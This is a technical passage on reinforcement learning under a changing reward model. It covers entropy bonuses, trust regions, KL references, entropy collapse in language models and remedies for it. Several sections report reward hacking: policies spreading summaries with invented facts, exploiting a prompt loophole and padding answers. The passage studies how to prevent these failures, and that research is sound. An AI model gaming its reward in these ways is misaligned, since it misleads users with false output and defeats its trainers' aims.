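$$pD + b\,\big[-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)\big]$$

At the maximum, the log-odds $x = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ equal $D/b$, so

$$p = \sigma(D/b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D/b}}$$

In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the bonus was 0.01. A gap of one standard deviation therefore gives $x = 5$ and $p = 0.9933$. If the gap doubles, $x = 10$ and $p = 0.99995$.

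Now suppose a refit swaps the two rewards. Under plain gradient ascent on $x$ without a bonus, the log-odds fall at a rate of $D\,p(1-p)$, and the time they take to return to even odds is

$$T = \frac{2x + 2\sinh x}{D}$$

The recovery time is about $158/D$ from $x = 5$ and $22{,}046/D$ from $x = 10$. For the same $D$, the policy that starts at $x = 10$ takes about 140 times as long to recover, although the two policies behaved differently less than 1% of the time. The factor $p(1-p)$ causes the delay, because it is nearly zero when the policy is nearly certain.

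Learning the original preference follows the same equation as unlearning it, with the sign reversed. A policy that starts from even odds therefore takes exactly as long to unlearn a preference as it spent learning it, so recovery takes longer the longer the old reward model stays in use. An entropy bonus limits the recovery time because it stops the log-odds from rising past $D/b$. If the bonus stays on during recovery, it also pushes the policy back towards even odds, which makes recovery from $x = 5$ about 40% shorter.

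With more than two actions, the policy can also get stuck on the way to the new best one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies a case with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, where the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. We can think of the third action as the one the old reward model scored highest. Each action's logit (the number that softmax turns into a probability) changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The second action's logit therefore rises over four times as fast as the best action's at first, because the second action is five times as likely. The policy moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) found that when the starting probabilities of the first two actions were swapped, the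 policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations.

### When the neglected action never comes up

TRPO uses the natural gradient, which divides the ordinary gradient by a measure of how much the policy's behaviour changes when its parameters change. In the two-action example that measure is $p(1-p)$, so the division cancels the factor that caused the delay. The log-odds then fall at the constant rate $D$, so recovery from $x = 10$ takes only twice as long as from $x = 5$. If TRPO could compute this gradient exactly, it would hardly need a bonus for recovery.

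In practice, TRPO has to estimate the gradient from samples. In 1,000 draws, the neglected action appears at least once with a probability of about 99.9% when $x = 5$, but only 4% when $x = 10$. A batch without the action provides no information about its new reward. GRPO compares answers within small groups, which are even more likely to miss the neglected answer. A group of eight includes it about 5% of the time when $x = 5$ and 0.04% when $x = 10$. When all eight answers are the same, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the new reward model.

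Fast updates can also do harm when they depend on samples. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that a method is guaranteed to reach the best action only if it reacts slowly when it keeps sampling a suboptimal one. If it reacts quickly, an unlucky run of samples can make the policy commit to the wrong action before it has tried the alternatives.

These samples are also useful for training the reward model, because people compare only behaviour that the policy produces. An entropy bonus keeps some rarely chosen behaviour in the comparison data, and without it, refitting the reward model may not correct a ranking that should change.

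For continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, the amount of exploration depends less sharply on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution, and the reward falls by $ka^2/2$ at a distance $a$ from the best action. The best standard deviation is then $\sqrt{b/k}$. Doubling the rewards reduces it by only 29%, whereas in the two-action example it cut the neglected action's probability by a factor of almost 150. This may be why a bonus of 0.01 was useful on the robot tasks, where the reward had a standard deviation of 1. With two discrete actions and a gap of 1, the same bonus would allow log-odds of 100, leaving practically no exploration.

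### Matching the bonus to the rate of change

If the bonus helps a policy follow a moving target, a faster-moving target should call for a larger one. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, derive a rule for this. In their bound, the performance lost in each round is at most proportional to

$$C_1\,\frac{\xi}{b} + C_2\, b$$

where $\xi$ is how far the best policy has moved since the last round, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term is the cost of following too slowly and the second is the cost of acting too randomly. The sum is smallest at $b = \sqrt{C_1\xi/C_2}$, so a best policy that moves four times as fast calls for twice the bonus.

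The proof supports an entropy bonus less strongly than the formula suggests. The drift term is originally divided by the learning rate, and $b$ appears there only because Wang and colleagues make the learning rate proportional to the bonus. One could use the same algebra to justify raising the learning rate alone.

Their experiments are better evidence, because they changed only the bonus in each algorithm. Across 12 tasks and four kinds of change (abrupt, linear, periodic and mixed), the adaptive bonus reduced the performance lost to change and sped up recovery after abrupt shifts. However, the experiments changed goals and physics and did not test a refitted reward model. By default, the method also estimates drift from the critic's errors, so a refit that only added a harmless constant to every score could trigger unnecessary exploration.

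*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another theoretical reason for a bonus. In its bound, the loss from incomplete optimisation falls exponentially with the number of updates when there is an entropy bonus, but only in inverse proportion to that number when there isn't. The difference matters most when the policy gets few updates between refits.

### Protection against a worst-case reward

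A separate argument for the bonus concerns how a policy performs before it has adapted to the new reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a policy trained with a KL penalty is also the best choice against an opponent who can alter the rewards within certain limits. Let $\pi_0$ be a reference policy, and let $u(a)$ be the amount that the opponent takes off the reward of action $a$. For a single decision,

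$$\max_\pi \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)\Big) = \max_\pi \min_{u \in U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - u]$$

$$U = \Big\{u : \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{u(a)/b} \le 1\Big\}$$

With a uniform $\pi_0$, the KL penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant, so both give the same best policy. In a task with many steps, the limit on $u$ applies in every state. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extends the idea to other penalties. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) starts from an uncertain reward and shows that planning for it is equivalent to adding a penalty on the policy.

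In the two-action example, with $D = 0.05$ and $b = 0.01$, the worst permitted change lowers the better action's reward from 0.05 to 0.043 and raises the other's from 0 to 0.043, making the actions equally good. No permitted change can lower the better action's reward by more than $b\log 2$, or 0.007, which is only 14% of the original gap.

A full swap of the two rewards lies far outside this set, because the sum is $\cosh(D/b)$, which is 74 here, and the limit is 1. Even a very large bonus can't bring the swap inside, since $\cosh(D/b)$ is greater than 1 for any finite $b$.

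The set does contain some other changes that reverse the ranking, such as a rise of 1 in the neglected action's reward while the other action's reward stays the same. The guarantee then ensures only that the policy will earn about as much as before, but the policy misses nearly all of the new reward.

Whether real refits fall inside the set depends partly on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. In the news-summary example with a uniform reference, drift falls inside the set, but only because every score went up. The columns for new judgements and refit noise fall outside it for every value of $b$. In both, the average score of the three summaries goes down, and because the exponential function is convex, the sum must be greater than 1. By the same reasoning, if normalisation fixes the average reward under $\pi_0$, the set excludes every refit that changes the reward.

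The guarantee still has some value, because it weakens gradually outside the set. For any change $u$, the guaranteed reward falls by

$$c = b \log \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{u(a)/b}$$

If the changes are roughly normally distributed across actions with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then $c = s^2/2b$. With the Atari settings, a refit that moves rewards by a fifth of their standard deviation gives $c = 0.005$, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. If the refit moves them by a full standard deviation, $c$ is 2.5 standard deviations and the guarantee is worthless. The bonus therefore protects against small refit noise, but not against new judgements that change the scores a lot.

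Eysenbach and Levine had earlier proved a similar result for the entropy bonus itself in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). Brekelmans and colleagues point out that when the analysis uses entropy without a reference policy, the worst-case changes can only raise rewards, which is an odd kind of robustness. Including a reference policy removes this problem.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested their result on four simulated-control tasks. Only the policies trained with an entropy bonus did well under the worst-case reward. But that reward was $r - \log\pi$, and its average is the ordinary reward plus the entropy, which those policies were already trained to maximise. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about refitted reward models. The best argument for the bonus is still that it speeds up recovery.

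### Entropy collapse in language models

Language-model policies often lose most of their randomness early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. Most measurements of it come from mathematics training where a program checks the answers, so the reward is fixed. These experiments measure how fast a policy loses randomness, but not how well it would handle a new reward afterwards.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply in every run without a countermeasure. According to a June 2025 summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, the runs covered eleven models. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Test performance $R$ followed the entropy $H$ closely:

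$$R = C - k\,e^{H}$$

Here $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing between, and $C$ and $k$ are fitted constants. A fit to the first 36 updates predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. Under this formula, performance can't rise above $C - k$, the value at zero entropy. If the same relation held across refits, a policy whose entropy fell to near zero while training on one reward model would have little room to improve on the next.

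To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues derived an approximation for the change in entropy in one update:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \Delta\theta(a)\big)$$

where $\Delta\theta(a)$ is the change in the action's logit. When the tokens that the policy already favours have high advantages, their logits rise, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. This was the case for most of training. A refit that turns the favoured token into a bad one makes the covariance negative, so entropy should recover by itself. But the two-action example shows how slowly this can happen once the alternatives are rare. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar approximation and notes that the calculation is much more complex for real transformer networks, where tokens share parameters.

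Later work disputes that better performance requires lower entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that switches on when entropy falls below its initial level and whose coefficient grows the longer entropy stays there. Entropy returned to about its initial level, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept improving until it exceeded that of the run without a bonus. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some experiments improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy, so it questions whether entropy and performance have a direct causal link.

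For a changing reward, the link between entropy and overconfidence may matter more. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy coefficient made this effect worse, and a positive one reduced it. A policy that gives wrong answers very high probability will be slow to drop them when a better reward model scores them lower.

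### Remedies and their results

Jin and colleagues also found that PPO-style clipping affects entropy. The usual upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one stops a token with a probability of 1% at 1.2%, but a token that starts above 83% can never reach the limit, so it holds back only the less likely tokens. Raising the limit to 1.28, a change known as Clip-Higher, prevented entropy collapse and increased entropy. Reducing the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 produced the worst collapse, because it let unlikely tokens with negative advantages fall further.

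Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The results below are average scores on mathematics tests. They come from *Recipe* (2025), a page Cui's team wrote for the documentation of the training library verl, and from *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The models and tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a column.

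| Method | verl, 7B model | verl, 32B model | Jiang and colleagues, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38.6 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Plain entropy bonus | – | – | 44.5 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | – |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 43.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 44.5 |
| SIREN (selective bonus) | – | – | 46.1 |

Each team's own method did best in its own comparison. When Jiang and colleagues tested Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the gains nearly vanished, and Clip-Cov did slightly worse than no remedy. KL-Cov kept entropy high, as intended, at more than ten times the level in verl's baseline after the baseline had levelled off, but turning high entropy into better answers is evidently harder than maintaining it.

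Other results support this. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that Clip-Higher prevents the collapse but does not stop performance from stalling later. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, found that Clip-Cov worked better than a general entropy bonus or looser clipping. But one run with Clip-Cov later collapsed to very short answers, and runs without it kept their entropy while their accuracy fluctuated.

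Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found that updates from tokens that lower entropy consistently outweigh updates from tokens that raise it, so they rescale the two groups to balance them. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) identifies four factors that govern each token's effect on entropy, and argues that earlier remedies adjust only one or two of them.

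### What the bonus costs

A constant entropy bonus keeps the policy permanently random. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) explains that the policy can reach the true optimum only if the bonus's coefficient shrinks to zero. With a changing reward, shrinking the coefficient to zero would also remove the protection against the next refit.

The mistakes caused by an entropy bonus can add up when one answer involves many choices. At $x = 5$, the policy picks the worse action 0.67% of the time, which hardly matters for a single choice but means nearly seven mistakes on average in an answer with 1,000 such choices. When the reward gap is small, the bonus outweighs it, and at $D = 0.005$ the policy picks the better action only 62% of the time. The right coefficient also depends on the scale of the reward, so a refit that changes the scale changes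 how random the policy is.

In language models, a plain bonus can also spread probability over nonsense. Suppose one token is right, and the other 99,999 in the vocabulary are equally bad. With $D/b = 5$, the best policy under the bonus picks the right token only 0.15% of the time, compared with 99.3% when there is just one alternative. To reach 99%, $D/b$ would have to be about 16.

Jiang and colleagues saw this happen with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy exploded by step 40 with a coefficient of 0.005. The model's token probabilities became almost uniform over the vocabulary, and its answers turned into meaningless strings. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion, but the margin between the two values is narrow. Long answers make the problem worse, because one strange token makes the next more uncertain. Their remedy, SIREN, computes entropy only over the most likely tokens, applies the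 bonus only at the most uncertain positions, and steers entropy towards its initial level instead of the maximum.

### Bonus, KL penalty or changed clipping

The plain entropy bonus is still common when there are few actions or the actions are continuous, as in A2C and SAC. Versions of SAC often adjust the bonus coefficient to reach a target entropy.

The original GRPO uses a KL penalty to a reference policy $\pi_0$ instead of an entropy bonus. With this penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}$. Meaningless tokens therefore stay unlikely, since the reference policy gives them almost no probability. But the penalty does little to stop the policy from narrowing to one plausible answer. If the reference policy gives an answer a probability of 50%, the penalty for becoming certain of it is only $b\log 2$. This may be why the KL penalty, like the plain bonus, failed to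 prevent entropy collapse in the experiments of Cui and colleagues. Many recent recipes for reasoning models rely on changed clipping or token-level controls.

When the reward model will change, an entropy target seems better than a fixed coefficient. The coefficient can then adjust if a refit changes the scale of the scores, and the policy keeps sampling some alternatives. For language models, the target should count only plausible tokens, as in SIREN. The experiments with these adaptive bonuses used fixed rewards, so the next test is to swap the reward model halfway through a run and measure how quickly each policy recovers.

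## What does a trust region guarantee when the reward moves?

In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues proved that, for a fixed reward, a policy cannot get worse if each update stays close enough to the previous policy. Refitting the reward model adds a term to the bound on the change in performance, and no limit on the policy can remove it. Even with a fixed reward, the steps that engineers take in practice are far too large for the proof to apply. Small steps are still useful for other reasons.

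### The bound for a fixed reward

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted return. It is hard to predict for a new policy, because new actions lead to new states. TRPO therefore maximises an estimate that changes the actions but keeps the old policy's states:

$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

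Here $\rho_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that the old policy makes to state $s$. The theorem limits how far this estimate can exceed the real return:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4 A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage, and the KL divergence is measured at the state where the two policies differ most.

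The estimate is correct for the first action on which the policies disagree, because the advantage already includes everything that would follow under the old policy. Errors arise only when the policies disagree at least twice, so the error grows with the square of the probability of disagreement. The factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ makes the penalty large in long tasks, where the policies have many chances to disagree and each disagreement has lasting effects.

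If the new policy is the same as the old one, both sides equal $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. An update that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the return.

### What a refit adds

Write $J_k$ for the return under the $k$-th reward model and $\pi_k$ for the policy at that point. The change in score from one update to the next is

$$J_{k+1}(\pi_{k+1}) - J_k(\pi_k) = \big[J_k(\pi_{k+1}) - J_k(\pi_k)\big] + \big[J_{k+1}(\pi_{k+1}) - J_k(\pi_{k+1})\big]$$

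The first bracket is the gain under the old reward model, which the theorem covers. The second is the effect of replacing that model while the policy stays the same. If no reward changes by more than $\Delta$ per step, this effect is at most

$$\Delta\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward change of 0.01 per step can lower the score by 1.0 and cancel a gain of 1.0 in return. Shrinking the trust region doesn't help, because the effect of the reward change doesn't depend on how far the policy moved.

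Part of this loss may not reflect a worse policy. Subtracting 0.01 from every reward lowers the score by 1.0 but makes the policy no worse. It is fairer to score the policies before and after the update with the new reward model, which cancels any constant shift in a task that never ends. The refit then affects the comparison only to the extent that the two policies behave differently, which a trust region limits. For a single decision, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows at most 7% of the probability to move from some actions to others, so the refit can change the comparison by at most $0.14\Delta$. However, this bound covers only the latest update, and the refit may also show that the previous hundred updates made the policy worse.

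The other option is to make the reward change more slowly. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model proposes weights for an extra reward that guides a team of agents. One version of the method moves the weights only part of the way towards each proposal, which bounds the change per episode. The paper presents this bound as a design principle, not a performance guarantee. If the weights move 10% of the way each episode, they take 22 episodes to make 90% of a correction. Smoothing spreads the same total change over more updates, and it delays the language model's new judgements as much as the noise in its proposals.

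### Why the bound does not certify real runs

With advantages up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is about 39,600. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01, the limit that Schulman and colleagues used in their robot experiments, has a penalty of 396, which is too large for the bound to be informative. If no action has an advantage below −1, even the worst possible policy can lose only 100 compared with the old one, because the discount weights sum to 100.

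The theorem can guarantee only tiny improvements. An update with a KL divergence of $D$ can raise the estimate $L$ by at most about $141\sqrt{D}$, and the theorem subtracts a penalty of $39{,}600\,D$. The guaranteed improvement is therefore at most 0.13, with the maximum at a $D$ of about 0.000003, over 3,000 times smaller than TRPO's limit. Refitting the reward model could cancel that improvement if it changed rewards by 0.0013 per step.

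For language models, the result depends on what counts as an action. If the whole answer is a single action, there are no later states, so $C$ is zero and the estimate is exact. If each token is an action and $\gamma = 1$, $C$ is infinite.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small. They replaced it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, used the average divergence instead of the maximum, and ignored errors in the estimated advantages. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later brought the theory closer to this practice with bounds that use the average divergence. Errors in the advantages are the bigger problem when the reward changes, because a critic trained on the old reward model can give an action's estimated advantage the wrong sign.

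The best support for TRPO's fixed KL limit is experimental. The natural gradient method, which uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead, never learned to make the simulated hopper or walker move forward, while TRPO did. But the reward was fixed in those experiments too.

### PPO's cheaper substitute

TRPO solves a constrained optimisation problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as highly inefficient. PPO's clipping needs only ordinary gradients. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but it bounds the unclipped estimate, not the return.

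Clipping also doesn't enforce its limits. Once a good action's probability passes the upper limit, nothing pulls it back, and updates for other actions can push it further because all actions share the same parameters.

Clipping also permits steps that differ widely in KL divergence. Raising a token's probability from 80% to 96% is within the usual clipping range, yet its KL divergence is 0.18, or 18 times TRPO's limit. Raising one from 1% to 1.2% is the same relative increase, but its divergence is only 0.0002. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes DPPO, a 2026 method that estimates the divergence directly and uses that estimate to decide which tokens to drop from the update.

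### What small steps achieve, and what they cost

In the earlier news summary example, 1% of the policy's output is fluent but contains an invented fact, and the old reward model scores these summaries highest. This table shows the fastest they can spread when each update has a KL limit of 0.01. The true reward again comes from the column for new judgements, and the two accurate kinds of summary keep their relative proportions.

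| Updates | Share with an invented fact | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.09 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.71 |
| 11 | 61% | −0.16 |

Suppose people compare new summaries after five updates. About a third of random pairs contain one summary with an invented fact and one without, up from 2% at the start. The reward model can learn from these pairs before most summaries contain invented facts. Without a limit on each update, a single update could have put invented facts in nearly every summary and brought the average true reward close to −1.

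For a single decision, if each update has a KL limit of $\delta$, then $n$ updates on a bad reward model can lower the average true reward by at most $n\sqrt{\delta/2}$ times the range of true rewards. This limits the harm from a bad reward model before it is replaced.

The protection is weaker in long tasks. If two policies choose differently 7% of the time at each step, they will agree at every step in fewer than one in a thousand 100-step episodes. The distribution of visited states can therefore change a lot in one update, even if the policy changes little in each state.

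Small steps make recovery slow. Once the new reward model gives invented facts lower scores, the policy needs about as many updates to abandon them as it took to adopt them. A larger penalty doesn't speed this up because the KL limit doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. To recover, the policy must also still sample the alternatives, so the entropy bonus matters. Engineers could loosen the limit for a while after each refit, but the policy would then respond faster to refit noise as well as to new judgements.

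The formula suggests that the size of the trust region and the refitting schedule should be chosen together. Refitting twice as often should allow a KL limit four times as large for the same movement between refits. None of the experiments discussed here varied both. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the policy trained between rounds of labelling, but not the size of its steps. An experiment that varied both would be straightforward and would show whether a tight trust region can substitute for frequent labelling.

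### A step limit does not limit total drift

A policy can drift far even when the size of each update is limited. Suppose a robot's policy draws a joint force from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. A KL limit of 0.01 lets the average force move by up to 0.14 standard deviations per update. After 100 such updates in the same direction, it has moved by 14 standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 100.

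A penalty for distance from a fixed reference policy limits how far the policy can move from that reference in total. If the reward model's scores span a range of $R$ and the penalty coefficient is $b$, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $R/b$, however long training lasts. But the penalty doesn't directly limit the size of any single update. As *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes, classical PPO keeps the new policy near the previous one, while language-model training almost always anchors the policy to the initial fine-tuned model.

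The bound $R/b$ depends on the scale of the scores, which can change at a refit. Lambert describes a solution from the first work on learning from human feedback with language models. A controller raised the coefficient $b$ when the KL divergence was above a target and lowered $b$ when the divergence was below it, by at most 2% per update. If a refit doubled the scores, the controller would need at least 35 updates to double $b$.

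Many recent recipes have dropped the reference penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and the Kimi models train without one, and that in TMax, a recipe for agents, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. These recipes still limit how far the policy moves from the version that produced the data. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) supports keeping that kind of limit. It reports that in training from scratch with a reward only at the end, GRPO collapsed when no penalty kept the policy close to the one that had generated the batch.

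Lambert explains the trend towards dropping the reference penalty by arguing that rewards from a checking program are much less prone to overoptimisation than those from a reward model. The argument for dropping the penalty is therefore weaker when the reward is learned.

### Moving the reference

A fixed reference can also hold back useful learning. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of updating it during training. A soft update blends the current policy's parameters into the reference after every step, and a hard update replaces the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals. They tested both on DPO, IPO and KTO, which train the policy on a fixed preference dataset without a separate reward model.

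Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used periodic hard resets with a variant of GRPO and a frozen reward model. The table gives win rates from both papers, but only rates in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-3-Base 8B, general chat | 18.2% | 27.3–27.7% |
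| IPO, same model and test | 14.4% | 28.1–29.5% |
| KTO, same model and test | 14.2% | 14.7–16.5% |
| GRPO, Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| GRPO, Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| GRPO, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, summaries | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| GRPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| GRPO, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, instructions | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| GRPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 27.6% | 27.1% |
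| GRPO, Qwen 2.5 3B, instructions | 52.8% | 49.2% |

The gains are large in about half of these comparisons and absent in most of the others. Gorbatovski and colleagues also had mixed results on summaries, where DPO with soft updates did worse than ordinary DPO at two of three model sizes. But their moving-reference policies kept their quality at distances from the starting model where ordinary policies had begun to deteriorate.

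If each stage between resets reaches its best policy, $n$ stages with a fixed reward give the same result as one stage with the penalty divided by $n$. Yet Ackermann and colleagues could not match the results of resetting by lowering the penalty alone. They argue that long stages bring the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

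Neither paper changed the reward model, but the same algebra predicts what would happen. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the reward models used in successive stages. With a fixed reference $\pi_0$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r_n/b}$ and depends only on the latest model. If the reference moves to the current policy after each stage, the result is

$$\pi_n(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(a) + r_2(a) + \cdots + r_n(a)}{b}\right)$$

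A moving reference therefore adds up the scores of every reward model so far. This should reduce the effect of refit noise, which partly cancels in the sum, but it also preserves old mistakes. In the news-summary example, the old model scores the summary with an invented fact 1 point above the short accurate one, and the new model scores the accurate one 2.5 points higher. After three stages on the old model and one on the new, the summary with the invented fact still has the higher total by half a point.

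*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, comes close to combining resets with a changing reward. The engineers trained a small model on tasks with checkable answers. When validation results stalled or fell, they reset the reference, because the KL penalty had begun to dominate the loss, and cleared the optimiser's state. Partway through, they added a penalty for answers that did not end properly. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp fall, but they also changed the data and other settings between stages, so the separate effect of the resets is unclear.

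### Resetting the policy instead

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, left the reference unchanged and moved the policy back. Their method keeps a running average of the policy's parameters. At intervals, it sets the policy to that average and then sets the average back to the initial model. It does not reset the critic.

One of their tests used a reward model that kept learning. One network translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the first was rewarded for the quality of the German. Both networks trained together without seeing any English reference text, so the second could learn to translate increasingly odd English. The table shows translation quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

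| Method | French to German, via English | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| English translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| No protection | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Extra training on the original translation task | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the gain in German without damaging the English. The ordinary KL penalty hardly helped, although a stronger one might have done more. The policy was reset only twice in 50,000 updates, and it regained its performance on the German task within 5,000 updates of the first reset.

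This is encouraging for a changing reward, but the experiment didn't include a run with the German translator frozen, so it can't show how much of the drift came from the reward model's training. On a second task with a fixed reward, writing positive film reviews, the improvement over PPO was within the margin of error. Restarting the policy between rounds of reward-model training is a more drastic version of the same idea.

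### Combining the two limits

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, a paper from the ICLR conference, penalise distance from the initial model $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$ together:

$$b\,\Big(\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)\Big)$$

This is provably equivalent to using a single reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\, \pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, a blend of the two policies. With ordinary PPO, the policy must satisfy both limits separately, and the overlap between them shrinks as the policy moves away from the initial model.

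Replacing PPO's penalty with the combined penalty raised its win rate over the initial model from 80.9% to 88.4% on a helpfulness task. Adding clipping raised it to 90.4%. The full method, DAR, also replaces the policy gradient with weighted supervised training. Its win rate averaged 92.4% over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. The lead was 15 points on summaries but only 0.3 on harmlessness. In those tests, another language model supplied the reward. With a separately trained reward model, DAR beat the initial model 54.2% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the next-best method.

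He and colleagues also report a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but they measure DAR's divergence from the blended reference and the other methods' from the initial model, which favours DAR. DAR's supervised training also matters, since a policy-gradient version with the same combined penalty became unstable.

The reward was fixed in all these experiments. With a changing reward, repeating the update formula gives

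$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(a)}{\pi_0(a)} = \frac{1}{b}\Big(r_t(a) + (1-\alpha)\, r_{t-1}(a) + (1-\alpha)^2\, r_{t-2}(a) + \cdots\Big) + \text{constant}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how quickly the influence of old reward models fades. At $\alpha = 1$ only the latest one counts, and at $\alpha = 0$ they all count equally. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one of the settings in the experiments, a reward model's weight halves after about seven updates. In practice, updates don't reach the optimum of each step, so the influence would last longer.

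With $\alpha = 0$, only the step limit remained, and the policy learned to write needlessly long answers, 8% of which never ended properly. This is direct evidence that limiting each step doesn't prevent reward hacking. *SIFR* (2026), a method for flow-based generative models, nevertheless limits only the distance from a moving average of recent policies by default, though it offers a fixed reference as an option. When the reward model will change, keeping at least a weak pull towards a fixed reference seems wise, because without one the policy never fully loses what it learned from earlier reward models.

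### Limiting the direction of updates

A trust region limits how far the policy moves but allows any direction. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, propose limiting the direction instead. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the main directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, they project each gradient onto between one and ten of these trusted directions and discard the rest of the gradient.

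They tested the idea on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. Under ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole within about 50 steps, despite a small KL penalty. With the projection, exploitation took at least 200 steps, and with a single trusted direction, exploitation had not become dominant by step 400. After two passes through the data, the score on problems without the loophole was zero with ordinary training and between 0.51 and 0.53 with the projection.

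Discarding most of the gradient may also slow learning in general, which could explain some of the delay. But the projected runs reached slightly higher peak scores than ordinary training (0.52 to 0.54, compared with 0.51), so they did not simply learn less.

The reward and the trusted directions were both fixed in this experiment. If the reward model is refit with judgements about behaviour that the clean examples did not cover, the policy may need to move in a direction that the projection removes. Deng and colleagues mention positive early results from updating the trusted directions during training, but give no figures.

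## Does training the policy and the reward model together converge?

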